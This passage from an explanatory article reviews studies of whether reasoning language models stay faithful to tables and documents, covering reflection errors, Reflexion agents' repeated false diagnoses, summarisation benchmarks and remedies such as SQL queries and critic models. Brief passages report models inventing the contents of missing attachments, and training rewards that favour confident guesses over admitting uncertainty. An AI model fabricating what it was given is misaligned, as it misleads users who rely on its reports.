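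Here models gave up right answers, whereas in the cycling example the model kept a wrong count. Ma describes some models that kept revising a correct answer without finding anything wrong, and others that speculated about evidence that wasn't in the table. In the groups, some dropped their own answers to agree with the rest. Ma did not count how often each happened.

The prompts may have encouraged the doubt. In a simpler variant, Ma added only the repetition step to the ordinary prompt. This raised scores on three tests by 0.5 to 4.2 points and lowered the FEVEROUS score by 2.5 points, so the elaborate procedure may have done more harm than repetition itself.

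Models that read images can also abandon a correct first impression as they reason. In *FREAK*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered one detail in realistic pictures so that it defied common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy. As they reasoned, their confidence shifted from the right option towards wrong ones, and they often contradicted their first choice. This happened even though the picture remained available to them, as the table did in Ma's test.

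### Agents that save a false diagnosis

A misreading can also persist after the reasoning trace ends. In a method called Reflexion, an AI agent that fails a task writes a note about why it failed and reads the note before its next attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

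Of 50 tasks that required at least one note, 16 had "frozen" memories, meaning that at least half of the later notes nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes for these tasks named the right object. In one task, every attempt began with the instruction to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, deleting the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, whereas with its notes it had needed seven and eight. It failed to solve the other 14 in ten attempts even without notes, so those tasks give no evidence that the notes did harm. The records for these 14 are also unclear. Dixit and colleagues report in one place that the frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve with notes, but in another they list none of them as solved.

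A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes, so this mistake may be confined to older models. But it solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its notes were still highly repetitive.

In another version, a simple program extracted the failed actions and the simulator's responses from the log, and the agent had to base its notes on these. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. The prompt also restated the task just above the list of failures, which could explain much of the improvement in naming the object. Either way, the agent wrote better notes when the prompt gave it the relevant facts than when it had to diagnose its failures itself.

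### When reflection helps

Early studies of prompted reflection were encouraging. Dixit and colleagues report that in 2023 Reflexion solved 91% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. Programming suits this method because the agent can run its code and see from a failed test which input gave the wrong result. Frozen memories were less common in the programming problems (4 of 23) than in the household tasks (16 of 50).

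Reflection has also helped without such tests. In *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) had models answer medical questions in stages. A model first wrote down relevant background knowledge and rewrote it if its factuality score was too low. This score was based on the probability a language model assigned to the text, so it required no outside source. The model then wrote an answer, which had to agree with the background knowledge and address the question.

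A classifier scored each answer against reference material, from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for agreement. The loop raised this score for all four models on all five sets of questions. On PubMedQA, a set of questions from medical research, ChatGPT's score rose from 0.585 to 0.682, and that of Alpaca-LoRA, a small open model, rose from 0.094 to 0.464.

These results suggest that reflection can sometimes work without outside evidence. Whether it does may depend on the kind of error. Many of the faulty answers in Ji and colleagues' study were irrelevant to the question. One answered a question about repeat heart operations in people over 80 with advice about vitamin C and smoking. A model can spot that by comparing the answer with the question, and it can find a mistake in arithmetic by redoing the sum. But 910 is as plausible a total for the northern shops as 950, and nothing in the trace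 shows that 410 came from the wrong column.

Part of the gain in some studies may come from having a second try. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. After being told which of their questions had failed, the models explained the failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

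The models kept their valid questions and replaced only the failed ones, so the score could not fall. If each replacement had been as likely to succeed as a first attempt (23.0%), the final score would have been 40.7% without any reflection. When the models had to invent questions from scratch, the same calculation gives 31.4%, more than the 28.1% they achieved after reflection. Failed questions may come from weaker models or harder versions of the task, so a second try without reflection would probably have done somewhat worse than these estimates. Still, Weatherhead and colleagues found that the models repeated the same type of fault in 97 of 120 classified failures. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others.

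In this case, someone else had also told the models which attempts were wrong. A model checking its own answer about a table gets no such signal after writing 910 unless it or another system rereads the table.

A separate model can provide that signal. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to check each segment of a trace against the table. The critic received the question, the table and that segment, but not the earlier reasoning, which might have misled it. When the critic flagged an error, the main model rewrote the segment, up to eight times. For Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger model than the critic, this cut the share of responses with a referencing error from 46.04% to 30.59%.

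## Whether models that reason more are less faithful to documents

Errors in a reasoning trace matter to most readers only if they reach the finished text. The cleanest way to test whether reasoning makes that text less faithful is to run the same model with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. Most studies instead compare a reasoning model with a chat model that also differs in training, size or age.

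### The same models with thinking on and off

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested several models both with and without reasoning. They had 28 models summarise 1,800 English conversations, which ranged from everyday chats to business meetings and film scripts. Every model received the same short instruction, "Summarize the above conversation". A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then scored the summaries on three measures:

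- completeness = key facts that the summary covers ÷ all key facts in the conversation
- conciseness = summary sentences that match a key fact ÷ all summary sentences
- faithfulness = atomic facts in the summary that the conversation supports ÷ all atomic facts in the summary

Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the version without reasoning, then the figure for the version with it. The last two rows compare a chat model with a separate reasoning model from the same company.

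| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% → 68.9% | 76.9% → 83.6% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% → 60.0% | 77.6% → 81.6% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% → 56.8% | 76.6% → 81.3% | 92.9% → 92.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% → 61.7% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1% → 71.7% | 75.8% → 83.4% | 96.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 59.6% → 81.7% | 76.1% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 96.4% |

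The paper gives DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score as 95.7% in the text but 95.3% in the results table. R1's scores on the six types of conversation average 95.7%, so the table's figure is probably a mistake.

In every pair, the reasoning model wrote fuller and more concise summaries, but the change in faithfulness ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to none. The half-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 was statistically significant, so the larger drop in Qwen3-235B is unlikely to be due to chance. The drops of 0.3 and 0.4 points in the smaller Qwen models might be due to chance. GPT-5 covered 22 points more of the key facts than GPT-4o with no measurable loss of faithfulness, but the two models came out more than a year apart and differ in far more than reasoning.

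Even comparing the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen and GLM models may not completely isolate the effect of reasoning. The two versions can be one network with a switch or two networks trained separately, and Alibaba has released Qwen3 models of both kinds. If the versions were trained separately, some of the difference in faithfulness could come from the training.

### What the extra errors buy

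The conversations averaged about 15 key facts each, and the summaries about 22 atomic facts. At those averages, a summary by Qwen3-235B covers about 1.4 more key facts with thinking and contains about 0.3 more unsupported statements (1.3 instead of 1.0). Someone who missed a meeting would probably accept the extra unsupported statements to get the added coverage.

It looks worse in medicine. In Qwen3-235B's summaries of doctors' consultations, the share of unsupported facts rose from 4.2% to 6.2%, while the share of key facts left out fell from 27.7% to 21.1%. A doctor who reads an incomplete note can still ask the patient again, but has no reason to question a plainly stated symptom that the patient never mentioned.

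The gain in completeness may also slightly overstate the advantage of reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro, itself a reasoning model, drew up the list of key facts with its thinking set to high. Human experts reviewed only the candidates it rejected on a second pass, so about 94% of the final key facts are its own selections. Other reasoning models may score higher partly because they select similar facts.

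The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also makes mistakes. Its balanced accuracy was 87.1% when checked against 2,625 human verdicts on individual facts. Random mistakes like these make the measured differences between models smaller. If the judge erred equally often on both versions of Qwen3-235B, the true gap between them would be about 1.9 points instead of 1.4. Zhou and colleagues rescored a sample of 8,400 summaries with two other judge models, and the models' faithfulness ranking stayed broadly similar.

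### Larger losses on shorter conversations

The drop in Qwen3-235B was not the same for all conversations.

| Type of conversation | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness, thinking off | Faithfulness, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Customer service | 266 | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 96.7% | 96.3% |
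| Screenplays | 12,868 | 95.6% | 95.4% |

Faithfulness fell by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the four shorter conversation types and by less than half a point on the two longest, as we would expect if reasoning dilutes the source text. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B produced roughly the same amount of reasoning whatever the conversation. If that were 1,000 tokens, a customer service exchange would make up about a fifth of the model's context when it began its summary, while a screenplay would make up 93%.

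The pattern also suggests that covering more did not make the summaries less faithful. On meetings, thinking raised completeness by 13.1 points, more than on any other type, but lowered faithfulness by only 0.4 points.

But only one model fits this pattern, so dilution is at best part of the explanation. Qwen3-14B's faithfulness fell most on meetings (by 1.1 points), and GLM-4.6 became more faithful on interviews and medical consultations when thinking was on.

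Zhou and colleagues advise using large models without reasoning where hallucination is the main risk. The comparison between the two Qwen models supports this advice, but it is odd given that the most faithful of the 28 models in the study was GPT-5, a reasoning model.

### More thinking in the same model

Varying the reasoning budget of a single model is a much better test than comparing trace lengths across models, because the training stays fixed. GPT-5-nano, for example, wrote the longest reasoning of any model in the conversation study and had a faithfulness of only 93.1%, but its small size could also explain the low score.

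Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-5 summarise how-to articles, scientific papers and tables from scientific papers at reasoning effort settings from minimal to high. They scored the summaries for faithfulness with two automatic metrics, AlignScore and SummaC, and for resemblance to human-written summaries. As effort increased, AlignScore fell and SummaC fell less steeply. Resemblance to human summaries hardly changed, so by these measures the extra reasoning brought no benefit.

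They then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 thinking tokens, using news instead of the how-to articles. Higher scores are better.

| Documents and scorer | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| News, SummaC | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Scientific papers, AlignScore | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
| Scientific papers, SummaC | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
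| Scientific tables, AlignScore | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Scientific tables, SummaC | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |

Summaries of all three kinds of source got their best AlignScore with a little thinking, and for news even the largest thinking budget scored higher than no thinking. On scientific papers, going from no thinking to 1,024 tokens lowered AlignScore by 0.13 but raised SummaC by 0.05. Unless one scorer is clearly better on scientific papers, we can't tell from this result whether those summaries became more or less faithful.

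The scores for tables are even less helpful because AlignScore's scores were nearly perfect at every budget, leaving little room for a difference to show. Models often misread tables in other tests, so AlignScore may also fail to detect wrong cells.

Yuan and Zhang used 100 documents of each kind and ran each setting once, so some of the variation in the Gemini scores may be noise. The decline in GPT-5's scores is less likely to be noise because it appears in both scorers' results. Yuan and Zhang attribute the decline to overthinking, in which the model elaborates on the source when it should be compressing it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not count the kinds of error that appeared at higher effort.

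### Why GPT-5 scored highest anyway

GPT-5 was also the most faithful system in the main part of the same study, with the highest average on both scorers. Yuan and Zhang compared three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5, all at medium effort) with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, on eight collections of documents. The reasoning models' lead over GPT-4.1 was clearest on long documents.

GPT-5 was more faithful than a model without reasoning, but it got worse the more it reasoned. These findings are compatible if its advantage comes from something other than reasoning, such as its training or style. The reasoning models in the study kept relatively close to the wording of the source, and among the other systems, the ones that rephrased more had lower SummaC scores. Sentences that repeat the document's own words may be easier for a scorer to match.

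Human ratings suggest that the advantage is real, though. People rated summaries from five of the systems, and GPT-5 came first for faithfulness (4.42 out of 5) and completeness (4.48) but last for conciseness (3.17). The conciseness rating seems to conflict with the conversation study, in which reasoning models were more concise. But that study measured conciseness as the share of sentences that matched a key fact, so a long summary full of key facts scored well, even though a human reader may find it too long.

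### When the prompt asks for the reasoning

Developers can also get a model that lacks built-in reasoning to work in stages. Yuan and Zhang tested eight such strategies with GPT-4.1 against a plain request for a summary. In some, the model first gathered material by extracting important sentences or by writing and answering questions about the document. In others, it drew up a plan, or summarised the document in chunks and then combined the results.

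Two strategies involved self-assessment. In iterative refinement, the model drafted a summary, criticised it against the document and revised it, repeating this until it judged the draft good enough or reached a set number of rounds. In self-consistency, the model wrote several summaries and a judge model picked the best. When the prompt contained no example summaries, these two strategies produced the summaries most similar to the human-written ones. Self-consistency did better on short texts and refinement on long ones. When the prompt contained two examples, the plain request did better than either strategy.

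The gain in resemblance came with lower faithfulness. Most of the strategies had AlignScores of about 60 to 62 out of 100, while the plain request scored above average on both faithfulness and resemblance. Across all twelve systems, the two measures had a correlation of −0.685.

This correlation overstates how much the strategies themselves trade one measure for the other. Most of the strategies differ little from one another on either measure, and much of the slope comes from the gap between GPT-4.1 and the three reasoning models, so it partly reflects the change of model. The comparison with the plain request is more useful because it uses GPT-4.1 on both sides. In that comparison, the extra steps achieved little that two examples in the prompt could not.

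Summarising in stages can introduce errors, as it did with one source text, a how-to article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks. The article advised lengths of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and said that raw pieces could be a little longer. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 kept this distinction. When it summarised the article in chunks and combined them, it gave 2 to 3 inches for all sticks. The summary from the extraction strategy left out the final cut, which makes the sticks.

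A GPT-based judge missed much of the difference in faithfulness between the strategies. It scored all five human-rated systems between 4.96 and 4.99, with the extraction strategy slightly ahead of GPT-5. Human raters gave the extraction strategy 3.98 and GPT-5 4.42.

### Leaderboards that point in opposite directions

The strongest claims that reasoning models hallucinate more come from leaderboards. When Vectara introduced its harder set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

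Summary length probably explains some of the gap between GPT-5 and Flash Lite, but not most of it. A summary with more facts has more chances to contain an error, and in the conversation study, GPT-5's summaries covered 43% more of the key facts than Flash Lite's. If GPT-5 also made 43% more statements on Vectara's articles, and each was as reliable as one of Flash Lite's, its rate would be about 4.7%. To get from Flash Lite's 3.3% to 10% through length alone, GPT-5 would need to make more than three times as many statements.

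The prompt's ban on inference may contribute, because a model that has reasoned at length about what a text implies may be more likely to include those implications. Vectara didn't test this, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether a model added implications or simply misread the text.

The ranking also changes with the test. Tamber and colleagues run a second leaderboard at the same company, which uses the FaithJudge method and covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) shows a selection of its results, in which the three best models are all reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an updated DeepSeek-R1. The next table compares the results of six models from that selection with their results in the conversation study.

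| Model | Reasons before answering | Unsupported facts in conversation summaries | Hallucination rate with FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.7% | 15.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 4.0% | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 4.3% | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.8% | 11.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 4.9% | 6.26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 5.5% | 20.74% |

GPT-4o has the fewest unsupported facts of the six models in one test and the second-highest hallucination rate in the other. The first column counts facts while the second counts whole outputs, and the versions of some models may differ. These differences could move a model a place or two, but are unlikely to move it from first to fifth. Someone who saw only one column could confidently draw the opposite conclusion about reasoning models from someone who saw only the other.

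*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language evaluation from the University of Hong Kong, also favours reasoning. It tested 37 models, 15 of them reasoning models, and GPT-5 ranked first in thinking mode and second in the mode that switches thinking on and off automatically. But the ranking combines faithfulness to the context with factual accuracy, so a model could rank highly largely because of its factual knowledge.

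### Training as a rival explanation

Training a model to reason might affect its faithfulness whether or not it writes a long trace. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work available by 30 August 2026, describes a study of 12 pairs of models before and after reasoning training. Four of the reasoning models were trained first on worked demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and all four improved on two sets of factual questions. Three others had only reinforcement learning, and all three got worse on one of the sets.

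Those questions tested memory rather than supplied documents, but the lesson about comparisons applies to both. All the models were reasoning models, and whether they became more or less reliable depended on the recipe. (The amounts of data and the rewards differed too, so the study can't say which ingredient was responsible.)

The rewards used in training are one possible explanation. If a model is rewarded for a right final answer but not for admitting that it can't tell, a plausible guess gets more reward than "unknown". Yu and colleagues find some support for this in training experiments, and cite signs that reasoning models decline unanswerable questions less often. Given a document with a gap, a model trained this way could fill the gap when it should report it. Turning its thinking off would not necessarily prevent this.

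### The standard that no comparison has met

Yu and colleagues drew on 312 papers and company reports, and closely examined 58 sources for evidence that better reasoning makes models less reliable. They found no comparison that established this.

Their test is strict. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability after some intervention, such as a larger budget, and ΔF the change in factual reliability. The intervention has the harmful joint effect if

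ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, fixed before the experiment. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to support both halves at once. The researchers must also use the same questions and the same scoring for both conditions, and change only the thing they are testing. For a change of budget, that means keeping the same trained model. Calling something a reasoning model, or pointing to its longer traces, does not count as measuring ΔR.

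Suppose a company doubles a model's reasoning budget, and its score on logic problems rises by 6 points while the share of faithful sentences in its summaries falls by 2 points. With margins of 3 points for logic and 1 point for faithfulness, the result would qualify if the measurements were precise enough. It would not qualify if the company had also changed the prompt or had never tested the model on logic problems.

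These studies don't settle whether models that reason more are less faithful to documents. One compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and found that answers were more reliable overall with thinking on, although some right answers became wrong. The prompts and the method of choosing tokens also differed between the two modes, so thinking may not explain the whole difference. In another study, accuracy and hallucination rose and fell unevenly as the reasoning budget grew, partly because the budget affected whether the models answered at all. A third found that reasoning traces containing a wrong fact led to worse answers, but hard questions could have caused both the wrong facts and the worse answers.

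The paired results described above don't meet the standard either. Zhou and colleagues used the same conversations and the same judge for both versions of Qwen3-235B, and faithfulness fell. But their other measures, completeness and conciseness, assess the summaries rather than reasoning ability itself. The two versions may also differ in training. Yuan and Zhang's effort experiment with GPT-5 is the closest in design because it varies only one setting of one model. However, it doesn't measure reasoning ability separately, and the summaries did not improve on the measures it does have.

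Yu and colleagues say explicitly that the failed test leaves open whether reasoning does harm. They chose their collection by judgement, not by an exhaustive search, and their "factual reliability" covers answers from memory as well as statements about a source. Most studies in this literature use trivia questions, so they could easily miss a trade-off that exists only for supplied documents.

The standard also requires more than many users need to know. Someone deciding how much effort to allow for summarising a report wants to know whether the summary will be complete and correct, not whether the higher setting is better at logic. The GPT-5 result is a fair reason for them to start with a low setting, and the Qwen result is a reason to expect fuller summaries with somewhat more errors if they switch thinking on. They can't tell from either result how large the effect will be on their own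 documents.

A better experiment would use one model, vary only its effort setting, keep the summaries the same length, and have people check every statement against the source. Researchers would also give the model logic or maths problems at the same settings to measure ΔR. The human checking would be the expensive part, but automatic scorers that disagree about the direction of an effect are a poor substitute.

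### The newest models

These comparisons cover only models from 2025 or earlier. They don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so their findings, whether a loss of 1.4 points or no loss, may not apply to those two models.

Greater size alone does not guarantee that a model stays faithful when it reasons. The largest of the three Qwen3 models was the most faithful without thinking, but its score fell the most with thinking on, to 93.9%. That is slightly below the 94.2% of the 14-billion-parameter version without thinking. GPT-5's results are more encouraging, since it matched or beat the models without reasoning in both summarisation studies.

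*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes newer tests for a related failure. These tests measure "input hallucinations", in which Claude misrepresents what it has been given. In one set of 500 prompts, the user requests work, such as a database query, that needs tools Claude does not have. Another 500 prompts refer to a missing attachment or contain a blank the user forgot to fill in.

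Inventing the contents of a missing spreadsheet is a serious error, and rewarding models for answering may well encourage it. But a model that passes every prompt with a missing spreadsheet could still mistake Alder Street's 2024 sales for its 2025 sales when it is given the spreadsheet.

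## Remedies applied while the model answers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-8B's prompt: "Use only the table. Do not omit, miscite, or fabricate information." They also told it to make every cited value match the table exactly. On WikiTableQuestions, the share of responses with a referencing error fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, or about 67 fewer faulty responses to 4,344 questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 77.14% to 77.51%.

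The drop in errors is probably real, but nearly nine tenths of them remained. The warning only repeats what the question already required and doesn't help the model find the right cell. Yang and colleagues tried one wording on one model, so a different wording or a stronger model might give a better result.

### Quoting the source first

A more specific instruction is to copy out the relevant rows or sentences before answering. For the shop question, the model would start with "Alder Street, North, Sales 2024: 410, Sales 2025: 450" and do the same for the other northern shops. Having a label beside each number makes the model less likely to pick 410 and makes the mistake easier for a reader to spot.

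Quoting does not protect against a skipped row, because nothing in the quotations shows that Dock Square is missing. The quotations are also ordinary generated text, so the model can miscopy them. A program can catch invented wording with a simple text search, but a real row that doesn't answer the question will pass. (Some systems force the copy to be exact, as the next section explains.)

Two earlier results are relevant to this remedy, although neither tested the instruction itself. Models that listed records one by one counted them far more accurately than models that didn't. But Qwen3-8B wrote out the cycling results row by row and still missed one. If quoting helps, it probably works best before any long calculation, since retrieval gets worse after unrelated reasoning.

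### Reading tables through code

The model can also write a short program or database query and let software read the table. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, the shop question becomes:

`SELECT SUM("Sales 2025") FROM shops WHERE Region = 'North'`

The software returns 950. It won't skip Dock Square, misquote a cell or add wrongly, and it works equally well on 40,000 rows. A query that counted first places in the cycling table would have returned 17.

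But the model still chooses what to ask for. If it writes "Sales 2024", the software correctly adds up the wrong column and returns 850. If it writes 'north' and the database is case-sensitive, no row matches. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports queries that ran without an error message but returned nothing useful, for example because the model filtered for "clip" when the data contained "Clip". The prompt had described the tables without showing their values. A user would probably question an empty result but might accept 850 because it looks like a normal answer.

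*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes models that make up column names, filter values and links between tables. Models can also pick the wrong table when a database has several. This is a semantic error, meaning that the model has misunderstood the question or the structure of the database. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025), wrong tables accounted for 22.4% of semantic errors on one benchmark and 35.0% on another. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o cut semantic errors by 48.7% to 80.4%, depending on the system, and today's models probably make fewer still.

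Programs can introduce errors of their own. *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding* (2025) describes a model that filled blank cells with zeros and then counted the cells below 4, which gave the wrong answer. The Winter Olympics table could cause a similar error because it lists the Soviet Union's golds as "\*7\*". A program that treated this entry as a blank would name Austria, with 4 golds, as the leader.

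*Table-r1* (2025), which is unrelated to the Table-R1-Zero model, compares the errors of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered in text with those of a coding model of the same size that wrote programs. Arithmetic mistakes were the most common error in the text answers. Programs reduced them but introduced errors in syntax and logic. The comparison is not quite fair to programs, since the coding model saw only the first ten rows of each table.

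Models that program better avoid many of these faults. *ProgramTab* (2026) sorted 200 failures of a system that used GPT-3.5-Turbo and traced most of them to faulty programs and queries. GPT-4o-mini, a later model, largely avoided those errors.

Code also reproduces any error in the table. If a clerk has typed 450 instead of 540, the query adds 450. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) found that marking the faulty cells for the model had a small and uncertain effect on accuracy. Giving it a repaired table helped much more when the model could use code.

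Code is the safest of these options for totals, counts and lookups in a clean table, because it prevents misquoted cells and skipped rows. Users should still check the query, especially the column names and filters. Code helps much less with a contract or a news article, where the answer is rarely in a labelled cell.

### Cutting reflection short

Most reflection in maths only confirms an answer, so developers have tried to remove some of it. This saves tokens and might also give a model fewer chances to repeat a misreading.

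Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for reflections that merely affirm what came before. They found that the first word of such a reflection, often "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the model could easily have continued with the solution instead. They blocked "Wait" whenever its probability was below a threshold.

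This shortened the output of five open reasoning models by 8.4% to 18.7% on average over four sets of maths problems, and accuracy changed by no more than one point. However, Liu and colleagues tried five thresholds on the same problems, then reported some models' results at 0.7 and others' at 0.9. A developer who had to choose the threshold in advance might get slightly worse results.

Kang and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short. One small classifier detected sentences that contained a possible answer. Another used only the question to predict whether reflection was likely to correct a mistake. If a correction was unlikely, the system stopped the reasoning at the first possible answer, and otherwise at the third. With this method, Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens on five sets of maths problems, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. A more cautious setting reduced token use by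 12% and accuracy by about one percentage point.

A third method, SAGE, uses the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, give an example in which a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They score a partial trace of k tokens by its average log-probability:

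Φ = (1/k) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

SAGE works as follows:

1. It keeps several partial traces and extends each by one reasoning step.
2. It keeps the traces with the highest Φ and discards the rest.
3. When a surviving trace produces the marker that ends the reasoning, it stops and writes the answer.

Ordinary sampling can miss a good stopping point because it picks one token at a time, and the end marker may not be the most likely next token. However, traces that ended at such a point ranked at the top when scored by Φ. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model already has the signal to stop.

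Huang and colleagues tested a preliminary version, which extended four traces token by token, on 100 maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several traces rather than from stopping early. Writing four traces to keep one can also take more computation than writing a single longer trace. They therefore trained models to produce the shorter traces directly. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, this training cut a 7-billion-parameter model's responses on one maths set from 3,871 tokens to 2,141 and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93%.

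These figures measure accuracy and length on maths problems, which come with no table or report, so they don't show whether shorter reflection makes answers more faithful. The experiment in which GPT-5's summaries scored lower at higher reasoning effort is more relevant, but it changed the whole reasoning budget, not just the reflection.

When a model has misread a table, the likely effect of removing text from its reflection depends on what that text would have done. Stopping the cycling trace after its first count would have avoided three useless checks and still given 16. But if a later check would have reread the table and found the missing row, stopping early would have kept the error. None of the three methods checks whether a reflection rereads the source. A high Φ does not reveal a misreading either, since the rest of the trace can follow very predictably from a wrong number.

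### Bringing the source back into view

Another approach is to show the model its source again rather than changing its reasoning. Sun and colleagues' system does this with images. Partway through the reasoning, it inserts a compressed copy of the image and a sentence such as "Let me see the image again". The compression keeps the image from crowding out the reasoning so far.

The method requires training, because the original model had not learned to consult an image partway through its reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on reasoning traces that contained such reminders. On five sets of visual maths problems, their system beat the previous best by 3.4 points on average. The systems also differed in their training data, so consulting the image again may account for only part of the gain.

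A developer could paste a text table again before asking for the final answer. This puts the correct 450 closer to the answer than the 410 in the trace. But the wrong figure remains in the context, and the model still has to find the right cell in the table. Repeating a long report would also use many tokens, although a few relevant pages might be enough.

It is also possible to raise the model's attention to the source without adding text. Xiang tested this on instructions. If the prompt has P tokens and the model is at position q, the method adds

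s × ln((q + 1) ÷ P)

to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, where s sets the strength. This multiplies their weight, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, by ((q + 1) ÷ P)^s. With a prompt of 100 tokens, a position near 10,000 and s = 0.5, the factor is 10.

Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With a boost of s = 0.5, the share of responses entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. But the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended, because the test required it to keep writing.

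In a more natural test with eight-turn conversations, late replies showed no extra echoing. The share of conversations that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% with a weak boost and to 91% with a stronger one. Each setting had only 32 conversations, so these differences could be due to chance. A constant boost of the same average strength did about as well, which suggests that the extra attention matters more than the formula.

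Following an instruction is much easier than reading a table, because almost any attention to "answer only in French" helps. Boosting attention to the whole shop table raises the scores of 410 and 450 by the same amount, so the ratio between their weights stays the same. The boost could shift attention from a wrong figure in the trace to the table, but it doesn't directly help the model choose between columns. Yang and colleagues saw fewer errors when they raised attention to the whole table, but only in preliminary experiments. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed models cannot try it.

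### Choosing among several answers

The remedies with the best evidence for tables rely on a critic. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of using one. The first, critic-based filtering, works on finished answers:

1. The model answers the same question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. The critic looks for referencing errors in each response.
3. The system keeps the responses with the fewest errors.
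4. The remaining responses vote, and the most common final answer wins.

The vote is necessary because a response can quote every cell correctly and still add the numbers wrongly. Suppose that of eight answers to the shop question, four are 910, three are 950 and one is 940. A plain vote gives 910. If the critic finds that all four 910 answers used the wrong column, the vote among the rest gives 950. The critic doesn't remove the 940, which comes from a mistake in addition, but the three 950s outvote it.

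The critic was the judge model, Sonnet 3.7, which again had the correct answer to each question, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. The table covers only the WikiTableQuestions items where some but not all of the eight responses had a referencing error.

| Model | Average response | Filtering only | Voting only | Filtering, then voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
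| Qwen3-8B | 64.59% | 70.44% | 70.84% | 73.49% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 61.83% | 62.05% | 65.80% |
| Llama4-Scout | 57.02% | 69.89% | 64.06% | 73.11% |

Voting needs no critic, so the difference between the last two columns is the fair measure of the critic's value. The difference is 2.65 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.75 for Distill-Qwen-7B and 9.05 for Llama4-Scout. On the financial questions of FinQA, the critic added between 0.6 and 1.9 points to plain voting.

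### Resampling a faulty segment

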